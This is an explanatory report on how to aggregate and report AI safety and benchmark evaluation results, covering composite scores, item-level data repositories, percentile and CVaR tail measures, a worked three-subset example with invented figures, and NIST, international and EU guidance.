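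The critical subtasks are the most useful addition because they are the same for every model and were not chosen for their scores. The worst subtask can differ between models, and choosing it from the results exaggerates how bad it is. Evaluators can also set a hard limit for the critical subtasks. With ten subtasks, the 10th percentile is at or next to the lowest score, so it adds little beyond that score. It is also a percentile of subtask averages, not of single responses.

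### The case for one score, and what limits cost

A single score makes comparisons possible. Rabanser and colleagues used one to show that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy over two years, a trend that would be hard to see in twelve separate metrics. Buyers and journalists also need to compare models without reading 19 benchmark papers. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore their dashboard, and 20 agreed that they understood what the score represented.

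Only 10 of the 21 respondents agreed that they understood what it did not represent, and 12 thought the dashboard made clear that one score cannot show an organisation to be safe. These are self-reports from a small convenience sample, but they fit the main objection to composites. A score of 60.9 is easy to read, but readers cannot tell from it that the component scores were 97.2 and 24.6. The weights are also a problem, because they reflect judgments about how much of one harm to accept in order to avoid another, and most readers will never see them.

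First excluding models that fail hard limits, then ranking the rest by a composite, answers much of this objection because the composite only compares models that are already acceptable. The ranking of two such models can still depend on the averaging rule, but a mistake there matters less.

Hard limits also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose the thresholds, and a model just below one gets a very different verdict from a model just above it. A limit of "no severe violations" also penalises thorough testing, because a larger test is more likely to find a rare violation. A limit on the upper confidence bound of the violation rate rewards thorough testing, because a model cannot pass a test of only a few items. If that limit is 1 percent, the test needs at least 299 independent items, the same number as for a bound on the p99.

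The number of limits also matters. If a model meets 20 requirements and has a 95 percent chance of passing the test for each, it has only a 36 percent chance of passing all 20 tests, assuming they are independent. An evaluator who sets a separate limit for every topic and language would reject many acceptable models or have to loosen the limits until they meant little. It is better to reserve hard limits for a few severe harms and devote most of the test items to those harms.

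## Shared item-level results: OpenEval and Every Eval Ever

Readers who disagree with the weights in a composite score can recalculate it with their own weights if they have its components. Recalculating a percentile or a CVaR requires the scores of individual items, which most publications leave out. Two repositories described in 2026 collect evaluation results from many sources in a common format. OpenEval holds the responses and scores for every item it covers. Every Eval Ever covers far more models and benchmarks, but most of its records probably contain only overall scores.

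### What the repositories hold

OpenEval stores one record per item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the position paper that introduces it, describes three levels of data: items, responses and scores. Each item includes its original text, reference answers and benchmark version. Each response includes the model, its settings and the exact input it received, which can differ from the item's original text. Each response has one or more scores. Readers can therefore rescore a response with a different judge, or use only the responses produced at a certain temperature.

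The repository contains over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, an average of about 67 responses per item. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. The OpenEval team converted much of the data from existing archives such as HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks and results. It also collected results to fill gaps and added datasets on topics such as cultural knowledge.

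Every Eval Ever (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) stores one record per evaluation run. Each record identifies who ran the evaluation, which model and settings they used, and what each score means, including whether lower is better. It also has fields for standard errors, confidence intervals and sample sizes. Prompts, responses and item scores go in a separate, optional file.

Contributors can convert the output of three widely used harnesses, the programs that run benchmarks and score the answers, and they also submit results from leaderboards and papers. Software checks the format of each submission, and a maintainer approves it. Accepted records are permanent so that others can repeat earlier analyses. A correction is a new record that supersedes the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a warning.

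On 4 May 2026, Every Eval Ever had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues break the runs down by platform, model, source and benchmark, but the breakdown does not include how many have an item-level file. The sources suggest that only a small minority do. About 71 percent of the runs come from alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, 12 percent from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and nearly 4 percent from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Papers and leaderboards normally publish only overall scores. If none of these runs has an item-level file, at most about 13 percent of the total can have one.

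The uncertainty fields are often empty too. On average across the repository's 31 source formats, 30 percent of results include the sample size behind their uncertainty estimate. The share of all results could be very different, because the formats vary greatly in size. For example, the share of results that name the platform that ran the model is 27 percent when every format has equal weight, but about 1 percent when every run does.

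The OpenEval team argues that sharing item-level data need not be expensive, because evaluators have already generated the responses and only need to convert, check and upload them. Storing and correcting a shared collection still requires continuing funds. Without shared data, researchers would have to repeat the runs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in Every Eval Ever would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the price of the models. This estimate assumes 1,000 items per benchmark and only about 120 tokens (word fragments) per item before any judging, so it leaves out the much longer work of agents. The scores alone cost almost nothing to store, since one score for every response in OpenEval would fit in 86 megabytes.

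### Faulty items and undeclared subsets

The OpenEval team used the repository to check the quality of individual questions. It took 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and the answers of 66 models from before November 2023. For each question, it calculated the share of models that answered correctly and the correlation between answering it correctly and the score on the rest of the test. This correlation should be clearly positive. It was 0.84 for one question but close to zero or negative for others, so models that did well on the rest of the test had no advantage on those questions.

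The hardest questions were the least informative. On 144 of the 567, fewer than a fifth of the models were right, although guessing among four options would succeed a quarter of the time. The average correlation for these questions was −0.02. Some may have been too hard for the models of the time, while others may have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. In a test of 72 newer models on MMLU-Pro, a revised version with more answer options, only 86 of 1,000 questions were in the hardest group, and their average correlation was 0.06. But at least 373 were so easy that 80 percent or more of the models got them right.

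Faulty items distort tail measures much more than the mean. If a judge wrongly gives 2 percent of items the top score on a 0-to-10 severity scale, the mean rises by at most 0.2, but those items make up two-fifths of the worst 5 percent.

Item scores can also reveal subsets that nobody declared. Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, is meant to test deduction. It presents facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. The OpenEval team grouped the items by which models answered them correctly. One group contained exactly the 240 items whose answer is "sheep". Another contained 326 of the 332 "wolf" items, and the third consisted almost entirely of "mouse" and "cat" items. The models' success therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name.

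A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro found that the main differences between models had more to do with the type of reasoning than with the subject, such as physics or psychology. The team used GPT-5 to help interpret these types and treats the result as exploratory. If the result is right, grouping questions by subject may combine ones with very different failure patterns. Anyone with the item data can regroup the questions and recalculate the percentiles.

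Explaining such patterns requires the question text, but published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. The position paper argues that openness also helps against this contamination, because developers can filter out the items they know about and outsiders can investigate suspicious scores. This is a reasonable response to accidental contamination, but openness does not stop a developer from deliberately training on the items.

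The paper therefore suggests several safeguards. Evaluators can keep some items hidden and compare scores on hidden and public items, but outsiders cannot inspect the hidden items, and a difference in difficulty between the two sets can look like contamination. Evaluators can restrict access to registered researchers, but fewer people will then be able to spot mistakes. They can also delay the release, for example by one evaluation cycle, but outside checks may then come too late for decisions based on the results. The paper acknowledges that it is still unknown how well these safeguards work in practice.

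Some evaluators never release their items. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a program in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. This protects strongly against contamination, but outsiders have to trust the agency's items and scoring.

### One benchmark, several scores

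Re-analysis of Every Eval Ever has mostly found differences between results reported under the same benchmark name. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another. The repository keeps both scores and records which harness produced each. For agents, the surrounding software can matter just as much. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 percent with Claude Code and 42.2 percent with CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1 percent, versus 42.2 percent with Claude Code.

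Pooling requires a common scale, but results labeled with the same metric can be in different units. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on one standard text if the calculation divides by the number of tokens, and 8.79 if it divides by the number of words.

Item-level files can show where a discrepancy comes from. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open models and compared the results with the official ones item by item. One benchmark asks whether two product listings describe the same product. The official and repeated runs each had 1,000 items with the same item numbers, but none of the items had the same content. A newer version of a data-processing library had put the listings in a different order before the benchmark drew its sample.

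In another benchmark, Pythia-6.9B's official answers were blank and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the software treated as the end of the answer. An evaluator with only the overall score would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

Other differences were due to chance. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge that samples answers at random, about 92 percent of the scores agreed. If a model gets an item right with probability p, two runs give the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82 percent when p is 0.9. The items with the worst scores in one run may therefore score well in the next.

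Such checks are rarely possible with published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,955 results, using run data from Every Eval Ever. It found that 96.5 percent of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or maximum answer length.

Only 1.8 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences may be sampling error, which the 5 percent threshold does not account for.

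### A fixed benchmark or similar questions

Item-level data also let a reader choose which uncertainty to calculate. In its February 2026 report on statistical models (AI 800-3), NIST names the two kinds of accuracy distinguished earlier: "benchmark accuracy" is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is accuracy on all similar questions. NIST tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

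Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. It might always answer the same 50 correctly, or it might have an even chance on every question. The usual formula gives a standard error of 5 points in both cases. That is correct for generalized accuracy, but in the first case the benchmark accuracy has a standard error of zero, since every run would give the same score.

With ten runs per question, a reader can tell the two models apart. The standard error for the model that guesses falls to 1.6 points for both kinds of accuracy. For the consistent model, the standard error of generalized accuracy stays at 5 points, because repeating the same questions gives no information about other questions. A reader can't distinguish these cases from overall accuracy and the number of questions alone.

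NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, shows that the usual formula's intervals for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond were much too wide. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then correctly report that its model did better on the test, but a buyer would have too little evidence that it does better on such questions in general.

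NIST also fitted a regression model that estimates an ability for every language model and a difficulty for every question. This narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. Such regressions usually assume that difficulties follow a bell curve, which may have little effect on an average but could badly distort an estimate of the worst 1 percent of questions.

The same analysis shows whether failures are concentrated on particular questions. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of data and one with questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, repeated answers to the same question were more consistent, and accuracy varied more from question to question. So the hardest table problems probably have higher failure rates than the hardest logic problems.

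### What a total can erase

Reynolds argues that evaluators should keep the detail that later users will need, because nobody can recover it from a total. Suppose that testers score 100 items before and after a change to the prompt, and the average stays the same. The three constructed sets from the first section are all compatible with this result:

| What happens to the items | Net change | Average size of the changes | Average deterioration in the worst-changing tenth |
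| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half improve by 0.2 and half get worse by 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nothing changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.8 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A user who needs stable behaviour on each item would object to the set where half the items get worse, while a user worried about serious failures would object to the set with ten very risky items. The set with the risky items looks perfect in every column, and its problem is visible only in the losses themselves.

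In Reynolds's simulation from the first section, a model does badly on the same items before and after a change. The estimated loss in the riskiest tenth was 0.7911, but the estimated deterioration in the worst-changing tenth was 0.0013. The simulation shows that the two tail estimates can differ widely, but it cannot show how often they do in real evaluations.

Using the same runs to choose the riskiest tenth of items and to measure their failure rate exaggerates the risk, and the error can be large. Suppose that 10 of 100 items fail half the time and the other 90 fail 30 percent of the time. The true failure rate of the riskiest tenth is 50 percent. If testers run each item ten times and pick the ten with the most failures, those ten will show a failure rate of about 61 percent, because many of them failed more often than their true rate by chance.

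If the testers instead use Reynolds's split, with five runs to select the items and five to measure them, the measured rate will be only about 36 percent. Five runs are too few to identify the riskiest items reliably, so most of the selected ones are ordinary.

Selecting and measuring items with the same runs gives a figure that is too high on average, because it picks the ten highest observed failure rates. Splitting the runs between selection and measurement gives a figure that is too low on average, because no ten items can have a higher true rate than the ten riskiest. An evaluator can report both figures as a rough range. A reader who has only each item's total number of failures can calculate the first figure but not the second, because the split requires results from individual runs.

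Reynolds does not ask developers to publish everything, only that someone be able to check the specific claim that a later user wants to make. Developers may object that such detail would reveal commercial secrets, but independent auditors, secure computers or sufficiently detailed summaries may be enough. The public would have to trust an auditor's competence and independence, and could use a summary to check only the claims that the developer had in mind when choosing the figures.

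Secrecy is also a weak reason for leaving out basic settings, because a temperature or a length limit reveals very little about how a company built its model. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs that had results from both the developer and an outside party. The developers' results included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outside results included only 16.6 percent of them on average.

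### What each form of reporting allows

The table compares six things an evaluator could publish for each subset, assuming that all subsets use the same severity scale and that the reader knows each subset's size and has chosen weights.

| Published for each subset | Percentile of the suite | CVaR of the suite | Sampling error | Comparing models item by item | Checking items and scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
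| One percentile | A range | A lower limit | No | No | No |
| A percentile with its interval | A range that allows for sampling error | A lower limit | Only for that percentile | No | No |
| Counts above fixed thresholds | Between two thresholds | A range, if the counts come with summed excesses | Yes | No | No |
| A quantile sketch | Within the sketch's error | Depends on the sketch | Yes | No | No |
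| Item scores without content | Exact | Exact | Yes | Yes | Can only flag suspicious items |
| Full item-level data | Exact | Exact | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Exact" refers to the tested items. Sampling error remains, and estimating it correctly for related items requires labels that show which items belong together.

Subset percentiles give a range for the suite's percentile, and their weighted average is a lower bound on the suite's CVaR. This holds because each subset's CVaR is at least as high as its percentile, and the suite's CVaR is at least as high as the weighted average of the subset CVaRs.

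If each subset has a 95 percent upper confidence bound on its p95, the largest of these bounds is a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the suite's p95, no matter how many subsets there are. The suite's true p95 cannot exceed the highest true subset p95, so the combined bound can fail only if the bound for that subset fails, which has a probability of at most 5 percent. The combined bound may still be very loose.

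Counts and sketches are much more informative, but they don't record which item received which score. Suppose 50 items have a severity of 0.4 and 50 have a severity of 0.6, and the two groups swap scores after a change to the prompt. Every item's score has changed, but the counts and exact sketches are the same as before. A sketch of the per-item changes would reveal this, but the evaluator would have to think to make one before discarding the item scores.

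Item scores keep this link even without the items' content, so they are useful when that content is hazardous or private. A suite about biological weapons may contain answers that would help an attacker, and one based on real conversations may contain personal details. The evaluator can publish each item's scores and subset with a coded identifier in place of the text. Readers can then calculate any percentile or CVaR, apply other weights, and compare models on the same items.

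Readers who have only coded data cannot score the responses with another judge or find out why an item behaves strangely. In the bAbI analysis, the OpenEval team could have found the three groups of items from the scores alone, but it needed the answers to see that the groups corresponded to animals. Such a reader could report the pattern and ask someone with access to the text to investigate.

Using an item's position as its code is unsafe, as the product listings in the HELM comparison showed. For its comparisons, Every Eval Ever uses a hash, a code calculated from the text of the prompt and the reference answer, so identical items get identical codes in every evaluation. But anyone who already has a prompt can calculate its hash and check whether it is in the suite. An attacker with a set of jailbreak prompts could then use the scores to look up which ones work on which model. If the suite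 contains private conversations, someone could also test guesses about what a person wrote.

Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but then only evaluators who share the key can match their items. An evaluator who cannot share the key could give auditors access to the full data and publish the coded scores for everyone else. Most readers could then check the arithmetic but would rely on the auditors to assess the quality of the items and the scoring.

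## A worked safety report built from three subsets

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester gives a model 1,000 items, and a grader scores each response 0 (harmless), 2 (minor), 5 (serious) or 10 (severe). The items might be everyday health questions in subset A, questions about medicines in subset B, and messages from people in crisis in subset C. The tester made C a larger share of the test than it is of real use because they expected most of the severe responses there.

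| Subset | Items | Score 0 | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 | 570 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 270 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 44 | 23 | 13 |

### Averaged figures and pooled figures

| Measure | A | B | C | Plain average | Average by item count | Pooled by item count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
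| p95 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| CVaR | 2.6 | 6.0 | 10 | 6.2 | 4.36 | 5.46 |
| Share scoring 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% | 3.67% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The pooled p95 is the 950th score, counted from the lowest. The first 920 scores are 0 and the next 44 are 2, so the 950th is 2. The pooled CVaR is the mean of the worst 50 responses, which are thirteen 10s, twenty-three 5s and fourteen 2s. They add up to 273, so the CVaR is 5.46. The average of the subset CVaRs, weighted by item count, is 20 percent too low.

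The weighted average of the p95s, 1.6, is close to the correct value of 2 only by luck. Exactly 95 percent of A's responses score 0. If one of those had scored 2 instead, A's p95 would have been 2, and the weighted average would have risen from 1.6 to 2.8, while the pooled p95 would have stayed at 2.

A reader who had only the subset p95s and CVaRs could use the bounds from earlier sections, but would learn only that the pooled p95 is between 0 and 10, which is the whole scale, and that the pooled CVaR is between 4.36 and 10.

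### Three choices of weights

The pooled figures above weight each subset by its number of items. Suppose the developer expects 80 percent of real use to resemble A, 15 percent B and 5 percent C. With these weights, the share of severe responses is 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0065.

| Measure | Item count (60, 30, 10) | Equal (33, 33, 33) | Expected use (80, 15, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
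| Mean | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| p95 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| p99 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| CVaR | 5.46 | 8.67 | 4.03 |
| Share scoring 5 or more | 3.6% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| Share scoring 10 | 1.3% | 3.67% | 0.65% |

The model's responses are the same in all three columns. If a customer had set a ceiling of 5 for CVaR, the model would pass with the expected-use weights and fail with the other two sets. Choosing weights involves a judgement about what the overall figure is for, so the evaluator has to declare them.

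Item-count weights describe the test as built and need no outside information, but they depend on how many items someone happened to write for each subset. If the developer added 1,000 more everyday questions to A and the model answered them as it did the first 600, the item shares would become 80, 15 and 5 percent, and CVaR would fall from 5.46 to 4.03 even though the model hadn't changed.

Equal weights avoid this problem, but they make the pooled results depend on how the evaluator divides the items into subsets. Splitting C into two subsets of 50 items each, with the same score distribution, would raise its share of the pool from a third to a half. The pooled p95 would rise from 5 to 10, the top of the scale, and CVaR would also reach 10.

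Expected-use weights are best for estimating how often ordinary users will get a severe response. They require usage data, which may be scarce before a release and out of date afterwards. The data also have sampling error. If the 5 percent for C came from 20 of 400 sampled conversations, C's real share could be anywhere from 3.3 to 7.6 percent. The pooled CVaR would then be between 3.7 and 4.5, with A and B kept in the same proportion to each other.

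These weights are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose to send only the kind of request that works. For misuse, C's rate of 10 percent is more relevant than any average. Expected-use weights also give little influence to small groups of users, such as speakers of a less common language.

Giving C extra weight because its failures do more harm would count that harm twice, since the severity scale should already reflect it. The extra weight would also make it unclear what population of responses the pooled percentiles describe.

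A model's overall accuracy on a real benchmark also depends on the mix of subjects. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly difficult for the 22 models it tested. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so a breakdown by those labels might look informative but separate the failures poorly.

The p99 changes abruptly with the weights. In this example, it is 10 whenever more than 1 percent of the pool is severe and 5 otherwise. If A and B keep their expected-use proportions, the p99 jumps from 5 to 10 when C's share passes 8.6 percent. CVaR and the share of severe responses rise gradually as C's share grows, so they are easier to interpret when the weights are uncertain.

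### Before the test

The first step is to check that a score means the same thing in every subset. Suppose C had a different grader, which gave a 5 to every response that the other grader would have scored 10. C would have fifteen 5s and no 10s, the pooled CVaR would be 4.46 instead of 5.46, and nobody could detect the difference in grading from the counts.

To test for such differences, both graders can score the same sample of responses. A good sample would include all 36 responses that scored 5 or 10 in a trial run, plus a random selection of the rest in case one grader detects harm that the other misses. A small random sample alone would help little, because only 13 of the 1,000 responses are severe and a sample of 50 would often contain none.

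If the scales do not match, the evaluator should report the subsets side by side, without an overall figure. Stretching two scales to the same range does not make their scores comparable, because the top level may mean "rude" on one and "dangerous" on the other. Replacing each score with its rank within its own subset is worse, because every subset would then have about the same distribution and C would look no riskier than A.

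The tester can get a valid overall figure later in two ways. If the tester saved the responses, a single grader can rescore all of them. If the graders agree on one event, such as "the response encourages self-harm", the tester can exactly pool the share of responses with that event, even though the graders' scales differ elsewhere.

Next, the evaluator should choose the weights, thresholds and tail share, and write them down before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick a flattering figure. From the same 1,000 responses, a developer could truthfully report a p95 of 2 and a critic a CVaR of 8.67.

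The plan should also specify the main comparisons between subsets, because with enough subsets some will differ by chance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, corrected its main tests for the number of comparisons and treated separate analyses of two benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench, as exploratory.

### Intervals for each subset

After the test, the evaluator pools the weighted distributions, computes the tail figures from the pool, and estimates their sampling error. Ten of subset C's 100 responses were severe, and the Wilson interval for this rate is 5.5 to 17.4 percent.

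| Subset | Severe responses | Rate | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 of 600 | 0% | 0 to 0.6% |
| B | 3 of 300 | 1.0% | 0.3 to 2.9% |
| C | 10 of 100 | 10.0% | 5.5 to 17.4% |

These intervals assume the items are independent. If C's 100 items were 20 scenarios with five wordings each, and the wordings were as closely related as those in the toxicity section, the interval for C would run from 3.6 to 24.6 percent.

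### Intervals for the weighted pool

The bootstrap can give an interval for any pooled figure. Here the evaluator resamples each subset separately, drawing 600 responses from A, 300 from B and 100 from C, and applies the weights before computing the p99 or CVaR of each new pool.

Drawing within each subset matters because the tester fixed the subset sizes in advance. If the 1,000 draws came from all the responses together, the number of C items would usually vary between about 81 and 119, which adds variation that the real test did not have.

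When items are related, the evaluator should draw whole scenarios instead of single items. Alternatively, the evaluator can fit a regression that gives each prompt its own baseline. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* used this method because it had tested the same prompts repeatedly under different conditions.

The large-sample formula for CVaR from the toxicity section also extends to a weighted pool. The evaluator raises all scores below the pooled p95 to that value, then computes the variance within each subset. She divides each variance by the subset's number of items, multiplies it by the subset's squared weight, and adds up the results. The square root of the sum, divided by 0.05, is the standard error of CVaR. It is 0.61 with item-count weights and 0.36 with expected-use weights.

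With item-count weights, nearly two-thirds of that total comes from C, although C has only a tenth of the items. Adding 100 items to C would reduce the standard error from 0.61 to 0.51 if C's weight stayed at 10 percent, while adding 100 to A would leave it at 0.61. Testers can therefore put most of their items where failures are common or varied and still weight the results by expected use.

### The subset with no failures

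Subset A had no severe responses, so both the bootstrap and the textbook formula treat its rate as exactly zero, and A adds no uncertainty to the pooled rate. With expected-use weights, the textbook interval for the share of severe responses runs from 0.31 to 0.99 percent.

But 600 items without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Since A has 80 percent of the weight, A alone could add up to 0.4 percentage points to the pooled rate.

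One simple remedy is to combine the Wilson intervals in the table above. For the upper limit, the evaluator multiplies the distance from each subset's rate to the top of its interval by the subset's weight. This gives 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51 percentage points for A, 0.28 for B and 0.37 for C. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.69, so the upper limit is 0.65 + 0.69 = 1.34 percent. The same calculation with the lower ends gives a lower limit of 0.41 percent.

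| Measure | Item-count weights | Expected-use weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share scoring 10 | 1.3% (0.8 to 2.3%) | 0.65% (0.4 to 1.3%) |
| p99 | 10 (5 to 10) | 5 (5 to 10) |
| CVaR | 5.46 (4.3 to 6.7) | 4.03 (3.3 to 4.7) |

The textbook interval ended just below 1 percent, so the expected-use p99 seemed certain to be 5. The corrected interval includes 1 percent, so the p99 could be either 5 or 10.

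The CVaR intervals in the table come from the large-sample formula and do not include this correction. If A's true rate of severe responses were 0.5 percent and everything else were as measured, the expected-use CVaR would be 4.67. That is already almost at the top of its interval, even without allowing for error in B and C.

### Hard limits and the published report

Suppose the developer has promised that no more than 1 percent of responses in any subset will be severe. The evaluator has to check each subset against that limit separately. The pooled rate with expected-use weights is 0.65 percent, so a model judged on that rate would pass even though C's rate is ten times the limit.

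A passes because its 95 percent upper bound is 0.5 percent. C fails because the lower end of its interval is far above 1 percent. B is undecided because its observed rate is exactly 1 percent and its upper bound is about 2.6 percent. With 300 items, B could have passed only if it had no severe responses, so a tester who expects an occasional severe response needs a larger subset.

The main results could be as short as this:

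> Subset C failed the limit of 1 percent severe responses (10 of 100), B was inconclusive (3 of 300), and A passed (0 of 600). Before testing, we set weights by expected use at 80 percent for A, 15 percent for B and 5 percent for C. With these weights, 0.65 percent of responses were severe (95 percent interval 0.4 to 1.3), and the mean of the worst 5 percent was 4.03 (3.3 to 4.7). Weighting by item count instead gave 1.3 percent and 5.46.

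The report should also include the twelve counts in the first table, so that readers can recalculate every measure here with other weights. To recalculate intervals for related items, readers would also need the results for each scenario.

To repeat the evaluation rather than just the arithmetic, other testers need the model version, the settings, the grader and its instructions, and the number of responses per item. They also need the items, or access to someone who holds them.

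### What official guidance covers

Three official documents overlap with these steps. NIST AI 800-2 is a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft in January 2026, and comments closed on 31 March. In early December, NIST's list of recent news included no final version, but it did include a newer draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help people get from AI.

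The second document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as the network's first best-practice document. The document is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests, mainly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as the example above, and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices still apply to a test like this one.

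The third is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The network's document notes that Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Broadly, the result should be correct for the test itself, carry over to real conditions, and be repeatable by others.

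#### Uncertainty

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the NIST draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark tested. According to a comment that Princeton University researchers sent to NIST, the draft names two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's responses and the choice of items, and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for other factors, such as prompt format. The researchers wanted evaluators to report how much results for each task vary between runs.

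The network asks for standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent, credible intervals. It also advises running several trials per item and calculating in advance how many items are needed. It gives no instructions for a weighted pool or a subset without failures, so an evaluator could follow its advice and still publish the interval from 0.31 to 0.99 percent.

Another of its recommendations would make small subsets even smaller. Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to get the best performance from a model should do so on separate items, so that they don't fit the prompts to the items they report. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of items for adjustment and 20 to 30 percent for the final result, though it says that absolute numbers matter more. With that split, C would have only 20 to 30 items left for the final result. If 3 of 30 were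 severe, the interval would run from 3.5 to 25.6 percent. For a small, risky subset, it would be better to adjust on a few items and keep most for the final test, or to write new items.

#### Subsets and weights

The network tells evaluators to identify the components of what they are measuring and measure each one separately. It also tells them to use the same scoring criteria and graders whenever they compare outputs, which corresponds to the first step above. It does not discuss how to weight the components when combining them.

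The network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice. With preregistration, testers agree on the experiments and draft the report of results before they start work on the model. An evaluator who did this would have to choose the weights and thresholds early, although the network does not mention them specifically.

NIST has also treated weighting as an open problem for CoRIx, an index that combines many indicators of how an AI system performs. NIST (2025) planned to explore weights for the indicators and develop ways to carry measurement uncertainty through to the result.

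According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires methods of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, to match both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. This rule doesn't directly address how to weight results, but an evaluator could extend it to them by reporting a pooled result weighted by expected use alongside the result for the worst subset, which an attacker would target.

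#### Disclosure

The NIST draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results along with the totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton group wanted stronger wording, because final accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the wrong charges and refunds in its study.

The network says that evaluators should keep full logs of the model's responses and the grader's decisions, and record the model version, provider, code version and all settings. An evaluator could meet this requirement without publishing the logs. If it released only a single average, outsiders could not apply other weights.

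The EU code relies more on giving selected experts access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's rule that companies must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and versions with the fewest safety measures. They must also follow strict confidentiality rules, so the public may never see the scores behind their conclusions.

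#### Percentiles and tails

The network recommends "worst-case statistics for risk assessment" and mean accuracy for typical performance. It does not mention percentiles or CVaR, or say how to combine worst-case figures from several subsets. The NIST draft says that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". Its advice on statistical analysis presumably included little on tail risk, since the Princeton group asked NIST to add it. The EU code requires internal validity, which should rule out presenting an averaged p95 as the suite's p95, but that is an inference from a general principle.

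The network's most useful instruction for tail figures is to document both the metric and the method of aggregation. An evaluator who averaged the three p95s could satisfy the advice on uncertainty by attaching a standard error to the resulting 1.6. If the evaluator also had to label the figure "average of subset p95s, weighted by item count", readers would at least know that 1.6 is not the suite's p95.
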